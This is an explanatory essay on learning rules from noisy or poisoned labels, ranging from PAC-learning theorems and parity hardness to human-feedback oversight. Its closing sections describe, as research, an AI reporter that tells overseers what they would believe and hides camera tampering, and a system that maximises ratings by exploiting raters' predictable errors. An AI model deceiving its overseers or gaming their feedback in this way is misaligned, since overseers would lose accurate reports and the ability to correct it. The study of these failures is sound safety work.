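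When the models failed, they often proposed a familiar rule instead. They described Atbash as a Caesar shift, and GPT-4o mistook base-7 addition for base-8 addition or for ordinary addition plus a constant. The wrong examples in the arithmetic puzzles were correct sums in base 10, so they followed a rule that every model could already apply. When one example in ten was wrong in this way, GPT-4o's score on base-8 addition fell from 22% to 8%, even with step-by-step reasoning.

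Average scores hide some of the effect of wrong examples. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved 65 of 100 Atbash puzzles both when all the examples were correct and when one in ten was wrong. But with the wrong examples, it failed 15 puzzles that it had solved with clean ones, and solved 15 that it had failed. Some of those changes would probably also occur between two runs on clean examples.

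Li and colleagues got better results by having the model propose rules from random subsets of the examples, running each rule as a program, and keeping the one that matched the most examples. The model then tried to improve that rule. With one wrong example in ten, this raised GPT-4o's score on the list puzzles from 36.9% to 57.2%. The approach is the old method of minimising disagreements, with a language model supplying the candidate rules. It doesn't penalise longer rules, so a revision that adds a special case for the wrong example would in principle beat the true rule.

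Models do sometimes bend a rule in this way, even when all the examples are correct. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes answered visual puzzles with a separate case for each example instead of a general rule. *INDUCTION* (2026) asks for a logical definition that fits several small artificial worlds, and some systems met every constraint with long formulas that split the data into cases. *ABD* (2026) asks models for exceptions to a default rule. A model could pass by declaring nearly everything an exception, so the benchmark also rewards answers that declare as few as possible.

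GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so these scores are probably too low for current systems. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) tested how models respond to exceptions by showing 14 language models a general pattern with a few anomalies that followed a rule of their own. After three anomalies, the models' predictions had moved by between 9% and 43% of the Bayesian amount. A Bayesian learner that gave such exceptions a prior of only 0.5% would have moved by more than 80%. The models also changed their predictions for cases well outside the range of the exception, with no visible step at its edge, so they had neither dismissed the anomalies as noise nor learned the rule behind them.

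*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for some failures. It examined the internal processing of models given arithmetic examples, one of them corrupted. It tentatively concludes that models represent both the correct and the corrupted rule, and sometimes fail to settle on the correct one at the end.

Choosing which examples to corrupt can do more damage than corrupting them at random. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) found that strategic edits to a small set of examples broke several systems that write programs from examples, including prompted language models. A defence based on voting worked only when the correct program had a clear lead, and on realistic tasks the lead was often about one vote.

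### When the odd label is intended

The worrying case for oversight is a rare, deliberate exception. Suppose the employee marks every explanation of what a medicine is for as "fine", except one. In that one, the chatbot correctly explains what paracetamol is for, but the employee marks the reply "breaks the policy" because the customer had just mentioned swallowing a whole packet. A learner that prefers short rules will treat this label as a mistake, although it may be the most important of the ten.

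Labelling more replies helps slowly. If the prior odds are 50 to 1 against the exception (5.6 bits) and 20% of labels are wrong, the learner needs about five replies like the odd one on average, because some of their labels will be wrong too. If one reply in 200 is of this kind, that means labelling nearly 1,000 replies. Having other people relabel the odd reply takes far fewer labels, because it is the only one so far on which the two rules differ. If three independent raters all mark it as a violation, their labels favour the exception by 64 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the prior odds.

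That calculation assumes that the raters err independently. The employee who searched only for milligrams made three wrong labels, which also give odds of 64 to 1 for the exception "unless the dose is in words", though the company never intended it. The milligram rule fits those labels without an exception and is at least as short as the intended rule, so a preference for short rules does not protect against it.

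## Which rules can be learned efficiently despite noise

Counting disagreements and weighing rules by prior probability both assume that the learner can go through all the candidate rules. This is easy with 1,000 rules, but the number can be far larger. Suppose the pharmacy describes each reply by 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a number or names a medicine, and considers every rule of the form "flag a reply if it has all of these features", known as a *monotone conjunction*. Each subset of the features gives a different rule, so there are 2^100 rules, or about 10^30. If 10% of labels flip at random, about 23,000 labels are enough for a true error below 10%, by Angluin and Laird's bound, but a computer that tested a billion rules a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all.

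The learner therefore needs a faster algorithm. Theorists call a class of rules *efficiently learnable* when some algorithm meets the PAC standard in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows like a fixed power of the number of features, n, rather than like 2^n. Under noise, the running time is also allowed to grow with a power of 1/(1 − 2η).

### Why minimising disagreements can be intractable

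Angluin and Laird proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the monotone conjunction with the fewest disagreements unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof, which Diochnos sets out in full, starts from the vertex cover problem. Solving this problem means choosing as few points in a network as possible so that every line between points touches a chosen one. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other hard problems.

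The proof turns a network with n points into a set of labelled examples with n features, one per point. Each point becomes a positive example that has every feature except its own. Each line becomes n + 1 identical negative examples that have every feature except those of its two endpoints.

A conjunction that requires a point's feature gets that point's positive example wrong, which adds one disagreement. It gets a line's negative examples right only if it requires the feature of at least one endpoint. Otherwise it gets all n + 1 of them wrong, which is more than the n disagreements from requiring every feature. The conjunction with the fewest disagreements therefore covers every line with as few features as possible, so finding it solves the vertex cover problem. For four points joined in a square, this conjunction requires the features of two opposite corners and contradicts 2 of the 24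 labels.

*Symmetric* rules are much easier to search than conjunctions, although there are twice as many of them. A symmetric rule depends only on how many features a reply has, as in "flag any reply with at least three warning signs". With 100 features there are 101 possible counts, and each count can be either flagged or not, which gives 2^101 rules. To find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, the learner groups the replies by count and gives each group its majority label. One pass through the data is enough because the choice for one group doesn't affect the others. In a conjunction, requiring one more feature changes the result for many different kinds of reply.

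The vertex cover proof applies to one method of learning conjunctions, and to samples that random flips would rarely produce. Diochnos points out that other methods can still learn conjunctions efficiently.

### Learning from averages

Without noise, a learner can start with the conjunction that requires every feature, then delete each feature that any violation lacks. With noise, one good reply wrongly marked as a violation can make the learner delete a feature that the true rule needs. The learner can guard against this by deleting a feature only when many of the examples marked as violations lack it.

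Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, turned this remedy into a general theory. In the *statistical query* model, the learner asks yes-or-no questions about a case and its correct label instead of seeing individual examples. For each question, it receives the fraction of cases for which the answer is yes, accurate to within a tolerance α that it chooses. Each question must be quick to evaluate, and α can't be extremely small.

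Anyone with enough noisy labels can work out these fractions. Suppose the question is "Does the reply mention tablets and break the policy?" Let q be the share of replies that mention tablets, P the share that mention tablets and really break the policy, and P′ the share that mention tablets and carry the label "breaks the policy". Random flips remove a fraction η of the true violations from P′ and add a fraction η of the good replies that mention tablets, so

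P′ = (1 − η)P + η(q − P), which gives P = (P′ − ηq) / (1 − 2η).

If 30% of replies mention tablets, 15% of labels are wrong and P′ is 21.3%, then the learner can calculate the correct average, P = 24%, without finding out which labels are wrong.

For other questions, the answer may be yes whatever the label. Kearns separates the cases where the label affects the answer, whose share is again q, from those where it doesn't. If r is the share of cases where the answer is yes regardless of the label, the formula becomes

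P = (P′ − ηq − 2ηr) / (1 − 2η).

The learner can estimate P′, q and r by counting in the noisy sample. Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies any sampling error, so keeping the same tolerance takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, the same factor as for minimising disagreements. If the learner doesn't know η, it can run the whole procedure for each of a grid of closely spaced values and keep the rule that contradicts the fewest noisy labels. This comparison is quick because it involves only one rule per value.

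It follows that any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently under random classification noise at any rate below one half. For conjunctions, the learner queries, for each feature, the share of replies that break the policy but lack that feature. The true share is zero if the rule requires the feature. Each answer is within ε/(2n) of the true share, and the learner keeps the features whose answers are at most ε/(2n). Any unnecessary feature it keeps has a true share of at most ε/n and so causes errors on at most that fraction of replies. Together, these features cause errors on at most a fraction ε of replies.

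This takes only 100 simple averages for the pharmacy's 100 features, which saves time but needs many more labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26 million labels are enough when 10% of them are wrong, compared with 23,000 for the impossible search. Kearns describes a better method for conjunctions in which only a few features matter. The number of labels it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

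Kearns found that statistical queries were enough to learn practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable without noise, including decision lists and high-dimensional rectangles. Many practical methods also work from averages, such as training neural networks with gradients averaged over large batches.

The noise rate can change over time. An employee could label perfectly all morning and get every label wrong for an hour after lunch, as long as the average rate stays below one half and the replies arrive in random order. Shuffling the examples makes such bursts look almost like ordinary random noise. But the error rate can't depend on which reply the employee is reading. Kearns warned that dropping this condition severely limits efficient learning unless the dependence has structure the learner can exploit.

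### Parity rules

A *parity* rule flags a case if the case has an odd number of the features in a secret subset. No company would write such a policy, but parities show the limits of learning from averages.

Without noise they are easy to learn. Let s₁ be 1 if feature 1 is in the secret subset and 0 otherwise, and so on. Every labelled case is then an equation modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three features, a case with features 1 and 2 is positive, and two other cases, one with features 2 and 3 and one with all three, are negative:

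s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0. This is Gaussian elimination, and it takes a computer a fraction of a second with 100 features. If the first label is wrong, however, the same steps give zero for all three unknowns. The resulting rule flags nothing and is wrong on half of all possible cases.

A learner could try many batches of labels to find one without errors. At a noise rate of 10%, about one in 38,000 batches of 100 labels has no errors, so this would work for 100 features. For 1,000 features, each batch would need 1,000 labels, and fewer than one batch in 10^45 would have no errors.

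A learner can find out almost nothing about a parity from averages. Any two different parities agree on a uniformly random case with probability exactly one half. Kearns proved that the correct answer to any statistical query is nearly the same for almost every parity, with a variance across parities of at most 1/2^(n+2) for n features. With 100 features and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the same answer is within tolerance for all but about one parity in 5 × 10^24, so the learner would need more than 10^24 queries to rule out even half of the parities.

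This lower bound is unconditional (its proof uses no unproven assumption), but it applies only to learners that rely on averages. Gaussian elimination combines individual examples, so it can learn noiseless parities despite the bound.

No one knows an efficient way to do the same with noisy labels. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the standard *learning parity with noise* problem with a random secret subset and a fixed noise rate below one half. The usual hardness assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm recovers the secret subset with constant probability once n is large. There are as many parities over 100 features as monotone conjunctions, so 23,000 labels would again contain enough information for a learner that could compare all the parities.

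The best-known improvement on trying every parity is an algorithm that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003. It groups examples that match on a block of features and adds pairs from the same group, which cancels that block. After several rounds, only one feature is left. Each round doubles the number of labels in each sum. If each label is wrong with probability η, a sum of k labels is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2η)^k)/2. With 10% noise and 16 labels, that is 48.6%, so the algorithm needs a very large number of sums for a majority vote. Its running time is about 2^(n/log n), up to a constant in the exponent, which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that, on uniformly random cases, a known reduction extends the algorithm to label errors that depend on the case, even when an adversary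 chooses them.

Cryptographers use the apparent hardness of learning noisy parities to protect messages. Two people share a secret parity. To send one bit, the sender picks a random case, computes its label, flips the label with probability 10%, adds the bit modulo 2, and transmits the case and the result. The receiver subtracts the correct label and gets the right bit 90% of the time. Sending the bit repeatedly in this way deals with the remaining errors. To an eavesdropper who can't learn noisy parities, the results look like coin tosses. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this hardness as a foundational assumption for both secret-key and public-key cryptography.

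### Halfspaces when the error rate varies

A *halfspace*, or linear threshold rule, gives each feature a weight and flags a case if the total passes a threshold. The pharmacy might give a reply three points for containing a number and two for the word "tablet", subtract four for "ask your pharmacist", and flag any reply with more than three points. Halfspaces can be learned efficiently without noise and, through statistical queries, under random classification noise.

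Under Massart noise, where the error rate varies from case to case up to a bound η, the true rule still has the lowest expected rate of disagreement with the labels. But Kearns's correction no longer works, because it subtracts the effect of a single known error rate.

In 2019 Ilias Diakonikolas and co-authors found the first polynomial-time algorithm for learning halfspaces under Massart noise with a guarantee that holds for any mix of cases. Diochnos calls this a major breakthrough. The algorithm fits a halfspace by minimising a penalty that is easy to compute. It then finds a region far from the boundary where the halfspace contradicts at most about a fraction η of the labels, keeps the halfspace's answers there, and repeats the process on the remaining cases. The final rule contradicts at most a fraction η + ε of the noisy labels.

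If every label has an error rate of exactly η, a learner that meets this guarantee has essentially found the true rule, because the true error is at most ε/(1 − 2η). If the rate varies, the guarantee can be nearly useless. Suppose 40% of replies break the policy, and the employee errs only on one ambiguous kind of violation. This kind makes up 5% of all replies, and the employee mislabels it 40% of the time, so the bound η is 0.4. The true rule contradicts only 2% of the labels, but a rule that flags nothing contradicts 38% and still satisfies the guarantee.

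Fast algorithms probably can't do much better in general. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) recounts later work proving that learning halfspaces under Massart noise is computationally intractable if the cases can come from any distribution. Researchers have therefore studied easier distributions, especially the Gaussian, in which each feature independently follows a bell curve. If the halfspace's boundary passes through the centre of the data, a polynomial-time algorithm gets within ε of the lowest possible disagreement rate. For other halfspaces, the best algorithm takes about d^(log(1/ε)) time, where d is the number of features, and statistical-query learners can't do substantially better.

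Those algorithms don't detect when the data aren't Gaussian or the noise isn't Massart. A *testable* learning algorithm either rejects the data or returns a rule with a certificate that its disagreement rate is within ε of the best halfspace's. It must rarely reject data that satisfy the assumptions. A new algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues does this for all halfspaces on Gaussian data, in time d raised to a power of log(1/ε).

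The algorithm first computes a candidate halfspace and cuts the space into thin stripes parallel to its boundary. It checks that each stripe contains the expected share of cases and that simple statistics within the stripe match a Gaussian's. It then searches the regions that fairly simple polynomials can pick out for any where the labels contradict the candidate more often than Massart noise allows. Testing takes more computation when noise is heavy. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a statistical-query learner needs an exponent of about 1/(1 − 2η)², up to logarithmic factors, where η is the bound on the noise rate. This holds even for halfspaces that pass close to the centre. The quantity 1/(1 − 2η)² is 16 times as large at η = 0.4 as at η = 0.1.

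The certificate also compares the candidate with the halfspace that best fits the labels as given, so labels that perfectly follow the wrong halfspace would pass every check.

Where the label errors fall matters when violations are rare. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, studied halfspaces that flag only a small share of Gaussian cases. If 1% of cases are violations and 10% of labels flip at random, only about one in twelve of the cases marked as violations is real, and the false ones are spread throughout the data. When ε is about equal to the share of violations, the best efficient algorithm needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², although a number proportional to d/ε would contain enough information. The difference is a hundredfold at ε = 1%, and a statistical-query lower bound suggests efficient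 learners can't avoid it.

Errors that concentrate near the boundary do much less harm. The learner can average the cases that carry the rarer label, and the direction of that average shows which way the boundary faces. Mislabelled cases near the boundary still pull the average in roughly the right direction, even if the labels closest to it are almost random. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that about d/ε labels are enough to find the direction, plus about 1/ε² to set the threshold. A company with two pools of labels could find the direction using careful raters, who make mistakes only on borderline cases, and then refine the rule with labels that contain random flips.

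### Hardness after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) time (Aaronson, 2026, *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*). The table shows what the main hardness claims for noisy learning depend on.

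| Hardness claim | What it assumes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Unproven, widely believed |
| Learning parities takes exponentially many statistical queries | Nothing unproven | Unconditional |
| Learning noisy parities takes more than polynomial time | Assumed directly | Unproven, widely believed |
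| Learning general halfspaces under Massart noise on Gaussian data takes about d^(log(1/ε)) time | Nothing unproven | Unconditional, but only for statistical-query learners |

The refutation doesn't undermine any of the four claims. The new 3-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it doesn't settle whether P = NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published in November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, don't settle it either. The refutation does remove the support for a stronger claim about conjunctions, that minimising disagreements must take time exponential in the number of features.

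The presumed hardness of noisy parity never depended on the hypothesis, and the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman already solved the problem in less than exponential time. The new algorithm offers no obvious attack, because the usual translation of noisy parity into 3-SAT needs on the order of n² variables, and solving a formula of that size would take longer than trying all 2^n secrets. Diochnos, writing three weeks after the refutation, still calls noisy parity a central open problem that is widely believed to be hard. The evidence for its hardness is mostly that nobody has found a fast algorithm. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, existing proofs that derive its hardness from worst-case problems cover only a limited range of noise rates.

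Some lower bounds for learning halfspaces under Massart noise with arbitrary data are unconditional, but they apply only to statistical-query learners. A 2022 result covers all polynomial-time algorithms, but it assumes that *learning with errors* is hard. This problem is similar to noisy parity but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number, and it is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reports that one describes a faster quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices with extra structure, while the other three raised the company's confidence in lattices without that structure. The 2022 lower bound relies on unstructured lattices, so the new papers slightly strengthen the case for it.

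## Errors that follow a pattern

Randomly flipped labels are easy for a learner to handle because the flips don't depend on what the reply contains. Real errors usually do. Some patterns of error only require more labels or a different cutoff, while others make the intended rule impossible to recover from any number of labels.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Suppose the pharmacy's employee marks 60% of violations "fine" and 10% of acceptable replies "breaks the policy". Of 1,000 replies, 400 are violations. The employee catches 160 of these, passes the other 240, and raises 60 false alarms among the 600 acceptable replies. The intended rule contradicts 300 labels, but the rule "nothing is a violation" contradicts only 220. On average no rule does better, because "fine" is the more common label for both violations and acceptable replies.

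The employee marks 40% of violations and only 10% of acceptable replies, so a model that estimates how often each reply gets marked can still tell the two apart. It fails only if it uses the usual cutoff of 50%, because no estimate gets that high. Any cutoff between 10% and 40% gives the intended rule. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the theory to telescope data, explains that under class-conditional noise in general, the learner can get the best possible scores directly from the noisy labels, and only the cutoff is hard to find. If a reply is a violation with probability q, the employee marks it with probability 0.1 + 0.3q, so a cutoff of 50% on correct labels becomes 25% on these.

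A company that knows both of the labels' error rates can calculate the cutoff, or correct the training penalty for them. If it doesn't know them, it can instead minimise the *balanced error*, which is the average of a rule's error rates on the two classes. The table shows the balanced error on the noisy labels, where the 220 replies marked as violations form one class and the 780 marked "fine" form the other.

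| Rule | Labels contradicted | Error on replies marked as violations | Error on replies marked "fine" | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | 30% | 27% | 31% | 29% |
| Flag nothing | 22% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flag everything | 78% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The intended rule now wins, for much the same reason as under random flips. Let k be 1 minus the shares of wrong labels in the two groups, which here is 1 − 0.27 − 0.31 = 0.42. Then

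noisy balanced error = (1 − k)/2 + k × true balanced error,

so the noise shrinks the differences between rules but keeps their order. According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Menon and co-authors proved that no other measure built from the two error rates keeps the same best rule whatever the noise rates and the mix of classes.

When violations are rare and the intended rule isn't on the list, using the balanced error can lead the learner to choose a less accurate rule. A rule that catches every violation but flags 5% of good replies has a balanced error of 2.5%, compared with 5% for a rule that misses a tenth of the violations and raises no false alarms. The learner would choose the first rule, although if 1% of replies are violations, it is wrong on nearly 5% of replies and the second on only 0.1%.

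All this works as long as the two error rates add up to less than one. An employee who misses 90% of violations can still provide useful labels if they wrongly flag fewer than one in ten acceptable replies. At exactly one in ten, they flag both kinds of reply equally often and the labels are worthless. High miss rates are plausible in oversight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that human auditors reviewing a stream of almost entirely harmless AI actions will struggle to stay attentive enough to catch the rare bad one.

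### When the error rate varies from reply to reply

Under Massart noise, the label error rate η(x) on each reply x is below one half. A mistake on x therefore adds 1 − 2η(x) expected disagreements with the labels, which is a positive amount, so the true rule still has the lowest expected disagreement rate.

But the order of the other rules can change. Suppose one rule is wrong on 10% of replies, all of them borderline ones that the employee mislabels 45% of the time. These errors add 1 percentage point to the rule's rate of disagreement with the labels. A second rule is wrong on 2% of replies, all of which the employee labels correctly, so its errors add 2 points. If the true rule isn't on the list, the learner will pick the first rule over the second, even though it makes five times as many errors. If the labels had been flipped at random instead, the learner would have picked the second.

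Theorists have also relaxed the requirement that error rates stay a fixed distance below one half. *Tsybakov noise* allows rates arbitrarily close to one half if few cases have them. The share of cases with a rate within t of one half must be at most A × t^(α/(1 − α)), for constants A and α. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of replies may have an error rate above 40%, and at most 1% may have a rate above 49%. Diochnos describes Tsybakov noise as a better model of mistakes near a rule's boundary.

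### Forged examples

An adversary who replaces whole examples is much harder to deal with. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that, for nearly any class of rules, no learner can guarantee a true error below ε if the adversary replaces at least a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. In their proof, positive and negative examples come from separate sources. Diochnos gives a version that uses a single source and needs only two kinds of case and two rules.

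Suppose 90% of the chatbot's replies are about opening hours and 10% say "the same again before bed". Both candidate rules pass the replies about opening hours, but only one of them flags "the same again". The company wants a true error below ε = 10%, so it has to get both kinds right. With probability η, the adversary replaces the next example with a "same again" reply that carries the wrong label. The learner then sees

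- a reply about opening hours with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε),
- "the same again" with the right label with probability (1 − η)ε,
- "the same again" with the wrong label with probability η.

The last two are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), which is one in eleven here. Of 1,100 examples, about 900 would be replies about opening hours, 100 would be correctly labelled "same again" replies and 100 would be forgeries. The learner sees 200 "same again" replies, half of them flagged, and it would see the same mixture if the other rule were true. A learner that usually picks the right rule in one situation must therefore usually pick the wrong rule in the other. An adversary with more opportunities than this can let some genuine examples through.

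More data and computing power don't help, because the two situations produce the same data. Kearns and Li's model lets the adversary know the learner's internal state and have unlimited computing power, but this adversary only has to know the right label for one kind of reply.

In Kearns and Li's summary, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error in the data, and by the same formula 99% accuracy requires less than about 1%. Learners can come fairly close to this limit. A learner that minimises disagreements with a large enough sample succeeds if the malicious error rate is below ε/4, where ε is the error rate allowed in the learned rule, although the search may take an impractical amount of computing.

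Kearns and Li also found that random noise can be almost as harmful as forgery when one kind of label is thrown away. Suppose the company keeps only the replies marked as violations, and some of them are good replies whose labels were randomly flipped. The learner can't tell whether an unusual reply is a rare kind of violation or a common kind of good reply. It could have told them apart by also looking at the replies marked "fine". For most kinds of rule, a learner that sees only the replies marked as violations, and knows only an upper bound on the noise rate, faces the same limit of ε/(1 + ε). With both kinds of label, it could tolerate any noise rate below one half.

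### Which labels the adversary can reach

An adversary who can change only labels may be harmless, or may be more dangerous than one who can forge whole examples, depending on who chooses which labels to change.

First suppose that chance determines which labels an adversary can change. For each example, independently with probability η, below one half, the adversary may flip the label or leave it alone. It can look at all the earlier examples before deciding. Diochnos presents a theorem by Robert Sloan that a learner that minimises disagreements with the labels needs no more examples against this adversary than under random flips at rate η. If 53,000 labels are enough for random flips at 40%, they are also enough against this adversary when η is 40%.

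An adversary that passes up chances to flip labels can only help the learner. If it took every chance, the result would be ordinary random noise, and with enough examples the true rule would very probably contradict fewer labels than any bad rule. Restoring a label that the adversary actually left alone removes one disagreement from the true rule's count. It also removes one from a bad rule's count if that rule gets the example right, and adds one if it doesn't. The true rule's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two with each restored label.

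This adversary can still produce errors with an obvious pattern, for instance by flipping only the labels of replies that give a dose in words. The pattern alone does not mislead the learner, because the wrong label still appears on those replies with probability at most η, and enough examples will show that the correct label is more common. But the company needs to know an upper bound on η. It can't rely on the lowest disagreement rate as an estimate, because the adversary can keep that rate low by flipping few labels overall.

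An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do far more damage than random errors, with fewer flips. Suppose the candidate rules depend only on how many warning signs a reply has, and 100 of 1,000 training replies have exactly seven. The learner gives all replies with the same count their majority label, so the adversary flips 51 of those 100 labels, or 5.1% of the training set. The learned rule then gets every reply with seven warning signs wrong, which is about 10% of future replies. Flipping 40% of all labels at random would have left about 60 of the 100 correct, so the majority label would probably still have been right.

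Diochnos, who classes this as poisoning rather than noise, proves a general version for such rules when there are many features, all feature combinations are equally likely and the sample is large. An adversary with a budget just over ε/2 can then force a learner that minimises disagreements to an error of at least ε. The two-rule argument shows that other learners are vulnerable too. If the adversary flips the label of each "same again" reply with probability one half, this changes about 5% of all labels and leaves no evidence of which rule is right. Choosing which labels to flip takes about half as many changes as forging examples because each flip both adds a wrong label and removes a right one.

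### Mistakes that raters share

If raters mislabel most replies of one recognisable kind by mistake, the effect is the same as if an adversary had chosen to flip those labels.

Suppose the chatbot now answers general questions about medicines, and raters approve or reject each answer. They judge correctly except that they approve every confident answer. One answer in ten is confident and false. The rule "approve true answers" fits 90% of the labels, while "approve answers that are true or confident" fits all of them.

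A learner that starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the first rule, and assumes that 10% of labels are wrong at random, would favour the second rule after about 70 answers. Each confident falsehood that the raters approve multiplies the odds in favour of the second rule by 9. Those answers will contain about seven such falsehoods, which together multiply the odds by more than a million.

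Occasional random slips don't change the outcome. If the raters also flip 10% of their judgements at random, their rule contradicts 10% of the labels and "approve true answers" contradicts 18%. These figures come from Angluin and Laird's identity, with the raters' rule in place of the true one. With the same substitution, their theorem gives an equally strong guarantee for the raters' rule. With 1,000 candidate rules, about 3,300 labels are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that the learner does *not* choose "approve true answers".

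A better method of analysing the same labels can't fix this. A second company might want answers that are either true or confident, perhaps to reassure its customers, and its raters might apply that standard correctly. Both companies would collect identical labels, so any learner would have to give them the same rule, and at least one of them would get a rule it didn't want. Kearns and Li make the same argument about errors chosen by an adversary.

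The intended rule is *non-identifiable*, meaning that more than one rule fits the labels. If errors may take any form, any rule fits any set of labels, because the labels it contradicts can be counted as errors. Guarantees for noisy labels therefore exclude some patterns of error in advance, for example by assuming that flips are independent of the reply or that no reply has an error rate above one half. The raters' labels would pass a check of either assumption if the learner took the raters' rule as the true one.

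The company therefore needs information from outside these labels. The two rules disagree on one answer in ten, so if a pharmacist carefully checks 29 random answers, there is a 95% chance that the rules disagree on at least one of them. If confident falsehoods made up only 1% of answers, the pharmacist would need to check about 300 for the same chance. But the pharmacist's labels help only if confident statements don't fool the pharmacist too.

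AISI treats systematic human error as an open research problem, and lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among its causes. It also notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness partly from tone and confidence, without being experts themselves. The raters' shortcut works when confidence goes along with knowledge, but fails on a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything.

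### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what a network that had learned the raters' rule might be doing internally. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given plan is carried out. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video looks normal. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

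The developers want to know about the tampering, so they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter has access to the predictor's calculations. Its training labels come from people who watch the video and answer the questions themselves, in situations simple enough for them to be confident.

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* answers by translating the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* answers by predicting what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree in the simple training situations. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

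If all the labels are correct, both reporters fit them perfectly, and training produces whichever one the network learns more easily. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on this case and find even it hard to solve. They add that if the human labellers ever make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

A wrong label favours the human simulator over the direct translator when the mistake follows from what people saw, such as taking a glass copy for the diamond. If someone presses the wrong key, the human simulator cannot predict the mistake, so the label counts equally against both reporters. If the network weighs evidence like the learner that was given confident falsehoods, a handful of mistakes that follow from what people saw will outweigh even a strong initial preference for the direct translator.

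In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train several reporters on labels from people who are likely to make different mistakes, along with a small set of extremely careful labels. They would treat a plan as suspect if any reporter flagged tampering.

### Which kind of error human feedback contains

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that errors in human feedback are mostly of the harmful kind, because raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore predicts their mistakes too, including the high scores they give to outputs that fool them. Yudkowsky concludes that a powerful AI system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

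In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia, the more optimistic of the two characters, grants that the argument sounds plausible as philosophy. But she points out that neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any other. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make an AI system perform a little worse.

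Her condition is close to what the theorems assume. The noisy labels in her example are random digits, so a tenth of them are right by luck. Out of 21 labels for a picture of a 3, about three are "3" and about two are each of the other digits. About 86% of the labels are wrong, but the correct one is still the most common because the errors are spread over nine wrong digits. Approval and rejection are only two labels, so every error goes to the same wrong answer, and the correct label is no longer the most common once the error rate reaches one half. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about confident falsehoods that raters approve every time.

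Yudkowsky's description also leaves out how common the error must be. An error can be regular and easy to describe but not common enough to change which rule best fits the labels. If raters approved only 30% of confident falsehoods, "approve true answers" would still contradict fewer labels than "approve answers that are true or confident". His argument applies fully to kinds of output that raters misjudge more often than not. A milder bias can still matter in a reward model, because the model learns to predict how likely approval is. It could score a confident falsehood above a hesitant one, even if it scored both below a true answer.

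Real labels contain errors of both sorts, and the overall noise rate doesn't show how many there are of each. To find out, developers would have to check labels separately for each kind of output where they suspect a shortcut. Networks can copy majority errors, as Larson and Leach's classifiers did with the placeholder pages.

It is less clear whether a network would also learn a general model of its raters. The theorems describe a learner that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements, and training a network doesn't guarantee finding that rule. A comment on Davis's dialogue cites an older essay by Christiano that compares two systems for labelling videos. One predicts what a person would say, so it might label a video "apple" if the video offered the viewer $100 to do so. The other recognises apples roughly as people do. Christiano suggested that a search for short programs would tend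 to find the first system and a search for small circuits the second. Simplicia's broader point that the outcome depends on how networks learn seems right to me.

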